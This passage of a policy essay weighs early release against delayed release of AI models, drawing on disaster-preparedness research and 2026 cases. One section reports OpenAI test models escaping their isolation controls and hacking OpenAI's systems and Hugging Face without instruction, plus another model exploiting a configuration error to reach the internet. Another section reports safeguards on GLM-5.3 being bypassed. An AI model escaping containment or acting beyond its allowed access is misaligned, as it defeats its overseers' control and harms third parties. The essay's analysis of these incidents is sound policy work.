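Flood insurance purchases are a clearer measure of alarm than election results, because each household decides every year whether to buy. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used records of every federal flood insurance policy in the United States over 18 years and of 643 floods that the president declared disasters. The government sets the price by flood zone and doesn't raise it after a flood, so a jump in purchases after a flood suggests that people have come to think floods are more likely.

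The number of households with flood insurance jumped immediately after a flood, but only by 9% at its peak, and then declined steadily. After nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Households had learned little new from the flood, since most communities already had decades of flood records and public maps showing which properties were at risk. Gallagher suggests that people either forget earlier floods or move away and are replaced by newcomers who never saw one.

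Purchases also rose in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The rise was about a third as large as in flooded communities, and it lasted six years. In the dispute over open weights, this supports the idea that a demonstration can prompt defensive work, since people who had only heard about the disaster did react. But they reacted much less than the people it had happened to. They also didn't seem to consider whether the news was relevant to them, because they responded just as much when the flooded town had a very different history of floods from their own.

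The alarm doesn't always fade. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, studied insurance after one large storm. Inside the official high-risk zone, the increase in coverage had vanished after three years. Just outside it, where insurance is entirely voluntary, the increase persisted. One possible explanation is that people outside the zone had learned that the water could reach them, while people inside had only been reminded of a risk they already knew about from the map. If so, the first attack with a new kind of AI capability could have a more lasting effect than another example of a familiar crime.

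Vaccination is a quick and permanent defense, and more children receive it after large outbreaks. *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?* (Oster, 2016) used data from several American states to compare outbreaks of pertussis, or whooping cough, with the vaccination records of children entering kindergarten the following year, within each county over time. After the largest outbreaks, the vaccination rate rose by 1.2 percentage points. Few children were unvaccinated to begin with, so this increase amounted to 28% of them.

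An average of about five cases in a county raised the vaccination rate by 0.4 points, and an average of about 150 raised it by 1.2, so 30 times as many cases produced only three times the response. This fits Alexander's expectation that a small disaster can be enough to prompt action. An outbreak in one year was generally not followed by more cases in later years, so the parents weren't responding to a real change in their children's risk. In *Does disease cause vaccination?* (2018), the published version of the study, Oster concluded that a model of parents as both myopic and irrational fits the facts best.

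The parents' attention was brief, judging by internet searches for the disease and its vaccine, which rose during an outbreak and fell back within a month or two. But a vaccination takes one appointment, and the child stays vaccinated after the parents stop worrying. An insurance policy, by contrast, lapses unless the household renews it, and a levee takes decades of funding. Reactive defense should therefore work best where people can finish the job while they are still alarmed. It should work better for installing software updates than for replacing a hospital's old equipment.

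Alexander's hope that hacking alone will alert people to bioterrorism depends on alarm about one danger spreading to another, and the evidence that this happens is mixed. Oster found that whooping cough outbreaks didn't raise vaccination against other diseases. *The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization* found that outbreaks before birth and in the first two months of life did. But even there, alarm spread only among childhood vaccines, which parents can get at the same clinic. Computer crime and the control of pathogens are much less closely related.

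The vaccination figures also count against the strongest form of the objection. About 95% of American children were vaccinated against whooping cough, most of them without an outbreak nearby to frighten their parents. Outbreaks had a small effect, among families who had so far declined or delayed vaccination. Routine preparation can evidently reach a very high level once a society has organised it. It is harder to say whether it can do so for a danger that nobody has yet experienced, because whooping cough was killing children long before there was a vaccine.

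### The attack on Hugging Face

Alexander's third case comes from AI itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the purpose. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack, according to OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

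Warning signs appeared before the attack. OpenAI's technical report traced the behaviour behind it to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This strongly supports the demand-pull account, because the people best placed to understand the danger had evidence of it on their own machines but responded fully only after an outside company was harmed.

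That response was large. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). By November, OpenAI said it was training its models without live internet access and tracking everything its most capable research models did. It also had teams of models test the barriers by trying to break out, and it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) lists these measures and reports that OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

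OpenAI also became quicker to act on smaller signs. Earlier in the year it had not acted on signs of escape. On 20 September, its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. One harmful incident seems to have made the company take later warnings seriously without waiting for another disaster.

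OpenAI asked two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In November, California's attorney general sued the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but made only 27 of them public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Altman has rejected the state's account. In the same month, OpenAI gave four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links that decision to political pressure, while OpenAI linked it to commitments it had made in a White House accord.

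All this followed an attack by a model that was not in circulation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. An incident therefore prompted the new defenses, and publishing weights is only one way an incident can happen. Step 4 of the objection, which says that serious defensive work starts when the weights are released, is wrong about this case.

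Supporters of early release could reply that accidents like this are rare, and that circulating dangerous capabilities would cause incidents more reliably. That is probably true, but the case for publishing would then depend on the attacks it made possible, and those attacks would have to be small enough to learn from.

The case is also narrow, because most of the new measures keep OpenAI's own models under control and do nothing for a hospital or bank that may one day face a criminal with a downloaded model. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window" in its policy paper and asks governments to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before hacking capabilities become widely available. But that is a proposal, and Healy and Malhotra's results give some reason to doubt that elected officials will fund it.

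It is also hard to say how much of the tightening was due to the attack. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the growing hacking ability of its models, which might have led to stricter controls anyway. Anthropic may also have acted without being prompted by an incident. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks and said it had decided to do so independently of any security incidents. That is the company's own account, though, and the Hugging Face incident was widely known in the industry that year.

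## The case for early release as inoculation

The inoculation argument holds that if companies and governments mostly act after something has gone wrong, it may be better for things to go wrong early, while AI models are too weak to do much damage. A developer releases each model soon after building it, some people misuse it in minor ways, and banks, schools, police forces and software companies learn to cope. When a stronger model comes out, they already have most of the defenses they need. Alexander expects small disasters to happen without anyone planning them. The inoculation argument goes further by implying that delaying a release deprives society of practice.

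The inoculation argument is also a stronger claim than the objection itself. Steps 1 to 5 imply only that a delay gains nothing, while the inoculation argument implies that a delay does harm, because defenders then have less experience when they face their first serious attacks, and those attacks come from a stronger model.

### From GPT-2 to gradual deployment

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions. It feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email and fill social media with abuse. It published those versions in May, August and November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the nine-month delay gave OpenAI time to study the risks at each size and gave researchers a chance to reduce them. They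 also hoped the public would use the time to become a little more skeptical of what they read.

That last hope is close to the inoculation argument, but GPT-2 was a poor test of it because hardly anyone seems to have misused the model. OpenAI watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It saw some talk of misuse, from people with little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone was writing code for it. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that the company had still seen no strong evidence of misuse when it published the largest version. Skilled groups, such as those working for governments, may have escaped its notice. But as far as anyone could tell, there was too little misuse for society to learn much from it.

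Jack Clark, who worked on the release of GPT-2, looked back on it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. The most disruptive use so far was one OpenAI hadn't listed, churning out low-grade text to make money. Clark also suspects that holding GPT-2 back led other people to build and publish similar models, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. If so, withholding the model may have put more models of its kind into circulation.

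Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, was one of those who replicated GPT-2. He planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. In July 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to build an open version of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. By July 2021 he had posted a defense of releasing such models, according to InfoQ (2021).

EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* argues mainly that some safety research requires access to a large model's weights, and that researchers should do it before such models become truly dangerous. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study. It also thought that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper describing it, because the paper showed everyone how simple such a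 model was to build. Finally, it argued that limiting access to language models would not fix society's vulnerability to manipulation, which cheap troll farms were already exploiting.

Only part of this is an inoculation argument. EleutherAI wanted people to use weak models to prepare for strong ones, but it expected them to prepare mainly through research, which doesn't require anyone to suffer an attack first. It also said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

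OpenAI made the fullest early statement of the argument in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", defining AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is generally smarter than humans. A gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to see the benefits and harms for themselves, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it was hard to plan without experience. Releasing weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which society had only one chance to get things right. But OpenAI also said the balance could shift, for example if releases gave too much power to malicious people, and that it would then change its plans significantly.

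OpenAI had in mind both selling access through its own service and publishing weights. The argument works for either, since a criminal can misuse a monitored service and the public can learn from it. So a developer could accept all of OpenAI's case for gradual deployment and still withhold the weights of every model it makes. The argument supports publishing weights only if people learn something important from open models that they can't learn from a service.

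Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, comes closest to making that claim. In his view, full access to models lets more people, with more kinds of expertise, find and counter threats. He compares heavy regulation to a medicine that leaves the immune system too weak to fight infection. But Howard also wants everyone to have the most powerful models, so his proposal lacks the main attraction of inoculation, a weak first dose.

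OpenAI later gave a different account of GPT-2. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's caution in 2019 as suited to a world in which AGI arrives in one leap, and contrasts this with its present policy of learning from each system in turn. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. The 2019 paper, which he co-wrote, supports him on at least one point. It described a staged release in which findings from the smaller models would guide decisions about the larger ones, which is very close to the policy that OpenAI now says replaced it.

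### The 2026 version

In the summer of 2026, when Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the general public, AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* revived the argument, tentatively arguing that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it. Public deployment here means letting anyone use a model, whether or not they can download its weights.

AI Futures Notes is mainly concerned with a model's use inside the company that built it. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for four months, since 24 February. A company could use an unreleased model to automate its AI research and build a stronger successor. If the first model has harmful goals, or serves only a few people at the top of the company, it can pass those goals or loyalties on to the successor. By the time anyone tests the successor for public release, it may be too late to intervene. Delaying public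 release does nothing to prevent this, and it leaves everyone outside the company less aware of what AI can do. AI Futures Notes therefore advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

Misuse by outsiders is a secondary issue in the piece, and the verdict on it depends on the period:

- Over weeks or months, delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably lowers the risk.
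- Over roughly one to five years, the effect is unclear. Releasing models one after another helps people understand the dangers and lets more defenders work on them.
- In the longer term, delay is likely to be harmful, though AI Futures Notes doesn't consider this conclusive.

Much of the worry about later periods is about a sudden jump in capabilities. If a much stronger model comes out when the public has seen only weak ones, society may be less prepared than if models had improved steadily.

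But a delay doesn't have to produce a jump. If a developer releases every model exactly six months late, the public still gets each model in turn, and each step up is the same size as before. The steps get bigger if the developer skips several models and then releases a strong one, or if somebody steals the strong one. The danger of jumps is therefore a reason to keep delays regular as well as short. AI Futures Notes acknowledges that a large, steady gap might even be the best strategy against misuse, because defenders would always have better models than attackers, but adds that this would take discipline and be quite costly economically.

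One alternative is to give the model only to selected outside partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos in its Project Glasswing. AI Futures Notes guesses, without offering measurements, that this misses most of the benefits of public release. Those benefits go beyond defense to include wide public awareness and a more even distribution of power, so the guess could be right even if a few partners can do most of the urgent defensive work.

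The piece also says that biological misuse is probably harder to defend against than hacking, but easier to prevent by having the model refuse dangerous requests. That is a reason to worry less about a monitored service, but not about open weights, since anyone with a copy can remove the refusals.

### When a small dose protects

Early release works as inoculation only if four conditions hold. The early harm must be small. It must resemble the later harm, or people will build the wrong defenses. Models must improve gradually enough for people to respond to one model before a much more dangerous one arrives. And the response must last until it is needed.

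An invented example shows how much depends on these conditions. A weak model does 1 unit of harm a month until defenders are ready for it, which takes 12 months. A strong model then arrives and does 10 units a month until defenders are ready for it, which also takes 12 months if they have not prepared.

| Case | Harm from the weak model | Months exposed to the strong model | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
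| Withhold the weak model, no preparation | 0 | 12 | 120 |
| Withhold the weak model, prepare at half speed for 12 months | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| Release the weak model, practice saves 8 months | 12 | 4 | 52 |
| Release the weak model, practice saves 1 month | 12 | 11 | 122 |

Early release does very well in this comparison if most of the practice carries over. If little of it does, society suffers the early harm and is hardly better prepared. The result also depends on p, the rate at which society prepares during a delay. The inoculation argument looks strongest if nobody prepares, and most of its advantage disappears if preparation goes at half speed.

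Open weights make it harder to keep the early harm small. Nobody can recall them if misuse turns out worse than expected, and a model that posed little danger at release may become more dangerous as people combine it with newer tools.

GPT-2 shows how hard it is to know whether an early harm will resemble a later one. Someone using OpenAI's 2019 list of misuses would have prepared for disinformation, impersonation and phishing, but not for a flood of low-grade text written for money. Clark also thinks OpenAI made its forecasts by imagining what a group as skilled as itself would do. Misuse actually spread when simple interfaces let much less skilled people use the technology.

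The jumps in hacking ability that AISI measured in April 2026 suggest that developers can't promise gradual improvement. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that society's resilience can keep pace. That is a sensible addition to the case for gradual deployment, since releasing every model promptly doesn't help much if the models improve too quickly.

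### How quickly the protection fades

Psychologists have tested inoculation against misinformation by warning people that somebody may try to mislead them, showing them a weakened example and explaining what is wrong with it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how long the protection lasts.

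Researchers asked 1,825 participants what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Some participants then saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and their average estimate fell from 84.3% to 79.5%. Others read an inoculation message before seeing the petition, and their average rose from 84.7% to 92.1%. Compared with seeing the petition alone, the message had a medium to large effect of 0.74 standard deviations.

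The effect was about half as large (0.38) when people saw the petition 8 days later, and over 60% smaller (0.28) when they saw it 29 days later. By then, one of the two statistical methods gave only weak evidence that any protection remained. Among people who read the message a second time, after about 8 days, the effect at 29 days was 0.48, although the difference between one reading and two could have been due to chance.

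The decay matters less for institutions than for individuals, because a software repair or a law doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The result for the group that saw only the petition is a more serious problem for the inoculation argument. These people saw the misinformation without any warning or explanation, and they came away more misinformed. Releasing a weak model and letting people encounter its misuse is closer to their experience than to that of the inoculated group.

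Supporters of early release could reply that the explanation can come afterwards, and Maertens and colleagues note that inoculation can help people who have already seen the misinformation. But somebody still has to provide the explanation. The researchers also wrote their weakened example themselves, in effect as a demonstration, without first releasing real misinformation to the public.

Reminding people of the threat did little by itself. In another of their experiments, which used videos about emotionally manipulative language, some people got a reminder after 9 days that misinformation is a threat. At 29 days they were about as well protected as people who got no reminder (0.26 against 0.23). People who were reminded how to spot the manipulation were better protected (0.44). If the same is true of AI misuse, a frightening incident will help mainly when people also learn from it what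 to do.

### Image generators

Open image generators are a better test of the argument than GPT-2, because the harm did occur. In August 2022, Stability AI offered the public a hosted version of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The company planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted version came out, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

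People soon built simple tools on top of Stable Diffusion, and Clark links these tools to a rise in the abuse of synthetic images. One of the worst forms is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people made or shared without their permission. This abuse predates Stable Diffusion. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues already cited an app for making deepfakes (fake pictures or videos of real people) as a warning that easy interfaces let unskilled people do harm. But a free model that anyone could modify made such pictures easier to produce.

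The main legal defenses came years later. In May 2025 the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the people shown. The act also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave them a year to prepare. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 the European Union added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to its AI rules, effective from December.

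| Date | Step | Time since Stable Diffusion's release |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | The model's weights begin to circulate | – |
| 19 May 2025 | The Take It Down Act becomes law | 2 years 9 months |
| 19 May 2026 | US platforms must remove images within 48 hours of a valid request | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 December 2026 | The EU ban applies | 4 years 3 months |

Exposure probably helped produce these laws, since they deal with exactly the harm people had experienced. It is harder to say how much open weights contributed. The American law also covers real photographs, which former partners were posting online long before AI could make fakes. Deepfake apps had already caused some of the alarm, and a badly guarded hosted service could have caused more.

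The laws meet two of the conditions for inoculation fairly well. The early harm resembles the later one, because a more realistic fake injures its victim in much the same way as a crude one. The response should also last, because the Take It Down Act applies to a picture regardless of which model made it, so legislators don't have to start again when a better generator comes out.

The case is much weaker on speed. Open models currently match the hacking ability of the best closed models within 4 to 7 months. If responding to a dangerous hacking model took 33 months, as long as the United States took to pass the Take It Down Act, attackers would be using much stronger models before the defense was in place.

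The early harm also wasn't small for the people who suffered it. While legislators deliberated, the harm fell on the people in the pictures, who are mostly women and girls, and not on the developer or most of the people who enjoyed using the model. A person who takes a vaccine accepts a small risk in exchange for their own protection, but here some people suffered the harm and others will get most of the benefit. Someone whose picture spread in 2023 can now demand its removal, but other people have already seen it.

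These defenses also don't stop anyone who kept a copy of Stable Diffusion, an open model, from making such pictures on a private computer. The American law therefore relies on punishing people who publish the pictures and limiting how far they spread. That is worth doing because a picture keeps causing harm while it stays online. An attack that shut off a hospital's computers or released a pathogen would leave nothing comparable to take down.

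## The case for using a delay to prepare

Someone who wants to use a delay to build defenses can accept most of the evidence that firms and governments are slow to prepare, but still dispute that a capability has to circulate before serious work can start. The best-known version of this position comes from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that restrictions can keep a dangerous capability from spreading for only a while, and that people should spend that time building defenses.

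### Why the time is limited

Toner was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep models that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious people indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, lock down model weights and build safeguards into the models. Toner agrees with them that AI may make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that somebody will try, and that one attack could kill thousands or millions. But she thinks a lasting restriction would fail because of how costs change.

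Training the best model costs more every year, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

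A policy can therefore have what Toner calls a frontier target or a fixed-capability target. A government that wants to slow down the leading developers has a frontier target, and it can watch the few computing clusters large enough to train the best models. A government that wants to stop a novice from engineering smallpox in a garage has a fixed-capability target, but more people can reach that capability every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium. She writes that an AI task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

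The adaptation buffer is the time this leaves for defense. In her account it starts when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it. For hacking, she suggests that governments use the buffer to:

- teach the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they will soon face, and help them change their security practices;
- encourage companies to build the best available models into widely used defensive software before attackers have models as good;
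- plan how the whole economy would respond to a major attack and recover from it.

For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for DNA and other key materials, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding the systems that detect outbreaks. She would also fund treatments that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can increase production quickly. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. Nothing on either list requires publishing a model's weights, and most of it doesn't involve AI.

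Toner wants to lengthen the buffer by making it end later and start earlier. Short, targeted restrictions would delay its end, and she approves of developers' current practice of keeping the newest models private, with open equivalents following after a lag. Better forecasts would let it start earlier. AI companies already run trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons, and from such evidence she judged that the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun.

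An early forecast can shorten the exposed period as much as a longer delay. If people start preparing F months before the developer could have published, the exposed period becomes L − p(T + F). With 12 months of work (L), a five-month delay (T) and a preparation rate of 0.5 (p), a forecast six months ahead reduces the exposed period from 9.5 months to 6.5. This probably overstates the benefit, because p is likely to be lower while the threat is only a forecast and defenders have no model to work with.

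Defenders may also have better tools than attackers throughout the buffer. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that the largest investors will keep producing the strongest models and could use them against the dangers of weaker ones in circulation. They add that this may fail if the capability strongly favours attackers, however good the defenders' models are. *Small models, big threats* (2026) gives the example of a government that has far more computing power than an attacker but may still find it harder to make and distribute a vaccine than the attacker finds it to design and release a pathogen. Toner counts defensive AI as one part of her strategy and doesn't rely on it.

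She admits the whole strategy may fail. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. Infrastructure operators might find it extremely hard to change their practices. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances". She still thinks making the most of a short buffer is a better plan than clamping down on access.

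### The buffer in 2026

The spread of advanced hacking ability in 2026 shows how short a delay can be. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that after giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack.

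GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because it considered the model so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in a test of attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview in 56. The extra two weeks of work on safeguards seems to have done little good. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time.

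That makes the buffer about five months, counting from Anthropic's announcement. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and the close match comes from a single benchmark. Epoch AI's broader index implied a lag of 6 to 7 months. Both figures are near or below the shortest delay Anthropic had expected.

Defensive work seems to have sped up after the weights came out. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, and Lambert's best guess is that more people and money were going into repairs. If so, the preparation rate before release was below 1. It was still above zero, because some defenders had been working with Mythos since April.

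*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) warns that a buffer provides time but not a plan for using it, citing China's response to Covid. China kept the virus almost entirely out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and few of the vulnerable elderly took them, so many people died when the restrictions ended. The objection would predict something like this, because people who are safe for the moment have little reason to get vaccinated. Yet the vaccines existed and China had time to distribute them, so a better campaign before the virus spread could have saved many lives.

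### Between a capability and a harm

Toner's lists don't explain how to find defenses for a new threat. Bernardi and colleagues offer a method. They divide the path from an AI system to a harm into five steps:

1. Development: somebody builds the capability.
2. Diffusion: it becomes available to various users.
3. Use: somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm.
4. Initial harm: the use succeeds, for example when a criminal gets into a company's computers.
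5. Impact: further damage follows from that success.

Withholding a model's weights limits the spread of its capabilities. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Society can make a harmful use harder or less attractive (avoidance), make it less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the damage if it succeeds (remedy).

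The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a particular person a convincing email to get into a company's systems. Suppose the company makes weapons, and the criminal wants to sell its designs to a foreign government. For avoidance, the company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find. For defence, it can train staff, install tools that flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people see the designs, each with a colleague's approval. As a remedy, it can keep some false designs on its servers so a thief can't be sure which are real. The foreign government may also need people who know how to build the weapon, so the company's own government can make it less attractive for them to work abroad.

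The objection relies on a phishing filter's need for examples, but the filter is only one of these measures. The company can hide its contact list, restrict access and plant false designs without having seen an email written by AI. None of these measures is complete protection, but an attacker has to get past all of them. The filter doesn't have to be perfect if a deceived employee can't open the files alone.

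Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, find and compare possible responses, put the best ones into practice, and measure whether they work. The results feed into the next assessment. In their sense, a society is resilient if it can keep doing this well. They recommend that developers release models in stages to give society more time to adapt.

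Each part of the cycle can start before an attack. Bernardi and colleagues cite two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to become widespread. But the best-known successes they cite came late. Society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion piece, describes how seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving helped road deaths begin to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles grew. By then, cars had been killing people for most of the century. These cases show that societies can adapt very well, but they fit the demand-pull account better than a plan to adapt in advance.

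### Preparing now without withholding

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan believe in preparing defenses in advance but doubt that withholding AI capabilities is worth much. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

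Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary a government measure is by how far it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Restrictions on publishing models can do all three. They are also brittle, because they depend on controlling a single point. Nuclear controls could at least focus on enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. In their view, a restriction gains a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to limit open models, then access to monitored services, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls would collapse and leave society with few other defenses.

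They would rather spend the money on resilience now. They want experts to use AI to test the security of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, with rewards for anyone who reports a flaw. To defend against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

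Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical evidence is the internet. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and society responded with better browsers, automated testing and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have used them well because they know their own systems and have more money than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful, because for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also think it plausible that government help with security would have reduced the damage. As with road safety, most of the defense they describe came after the attacks.

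They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time if done well. In practice this is close to Toner's position, though she values the delay more and they worry more about what restrictions could lead to.

Showing that defenders can prepare before a capability circulates would refute the objection, but it would not settle whether a developer should withhold the capability. Even if defenders worked at full speed, the benefits of a few months' delay might not outweigh the losses to people who would have used the model well, some of whom are defenders themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the acceptable risk of a release depend on how much harm society can absorb at the time, much as a readiness condition does. But it also counts open weights as a way to increase that capacity,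 since they let defenders build and adapt their own tools.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments haven't done more to prepare because resilience requires many bodies to act together. In the United States, Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to get help to thousands of hospitals and schools. The federal government does this badly because it has accumulated so many procedures and veto points. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, since a president can do it with one order, and it is satisfying to put the burden on whoever created the risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts internationally as "uneven and largely untested".

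Even if this explanation correctly predicts little preparation before an attack, that doesn't necessarily support the objection. The preparation rate p is a ratio, so if the obstacle is a legislature that stays slow after the weights come out, p could be close to 1 even though hardly anything gets done. The work would then take many years either way, and publishing early would only start the attacks sooner. The objection holds only if governments become much faster once a capability circulates. Some disasters have made governments faster, but most of the floods and storms that Healy and Malhotra studied did not.

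### What each kind of defense needs

A single preparation rate hides large differences between defenses. It helps to sort them by what defenders must have before they can start.

| Kind of defense | Examples | What defenders need | How much they can do before circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Backups, protective equipment, disease monitoring | Money and staff | Most of it |
| At a supply point | Screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials | A list of known dangers and the cooperation of nearly every seller | Most of it, for known dangers |
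| Sample-based | Phishing filters, a vaccine against a new pathogen | Examples of the attack, or good imitations | Little, unless imitations are good enough |

General defenses work whatever the attack. A hospital with good backups can restore its records whether a person or an AI model wrote the ransomware, so it can prepare without attack data or a description of the new threat. Ordinary ransomware already gives it a reason to spend the money. A preparation rate near zero is therefore implausible here, though a low one is possible. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals, utilities and ports chronically underinvest in security, and that security companies have little incentive to design products for such a small and varied market. Governments can create the demand. ARPA-H is spending over $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems, and Ee and Kraprayoon suggest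 that agencies also promise to buy any tool that performs well enough.

Defenses at a supply point control something the attacker has to obtain. Sellers of synthetic DNA can check orders against known pathogens, so they don't have to wait for an attack either. But an attacker can buy from a seller that doesn't check, and a seller that does check bears the cost while mostly protecting other people. So if screening is voluntary, p may be low. An attack might not raise p much, because sellers would still bear the cost, but a law could raise it before any attack.

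The objection is most convincing for sample-based defenses. *Small models, big threats* notes that spam and spam filters have developed together for decades, and a filter's makers can't train it on tricks that nobody has tried. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) anticipated that if each attack needs its own defense, defenses will take more time and skill to develop and be more likely to need outside funding. A preparation rate near zero is plausible here if defenders can't produce realistic imitations of attacks.

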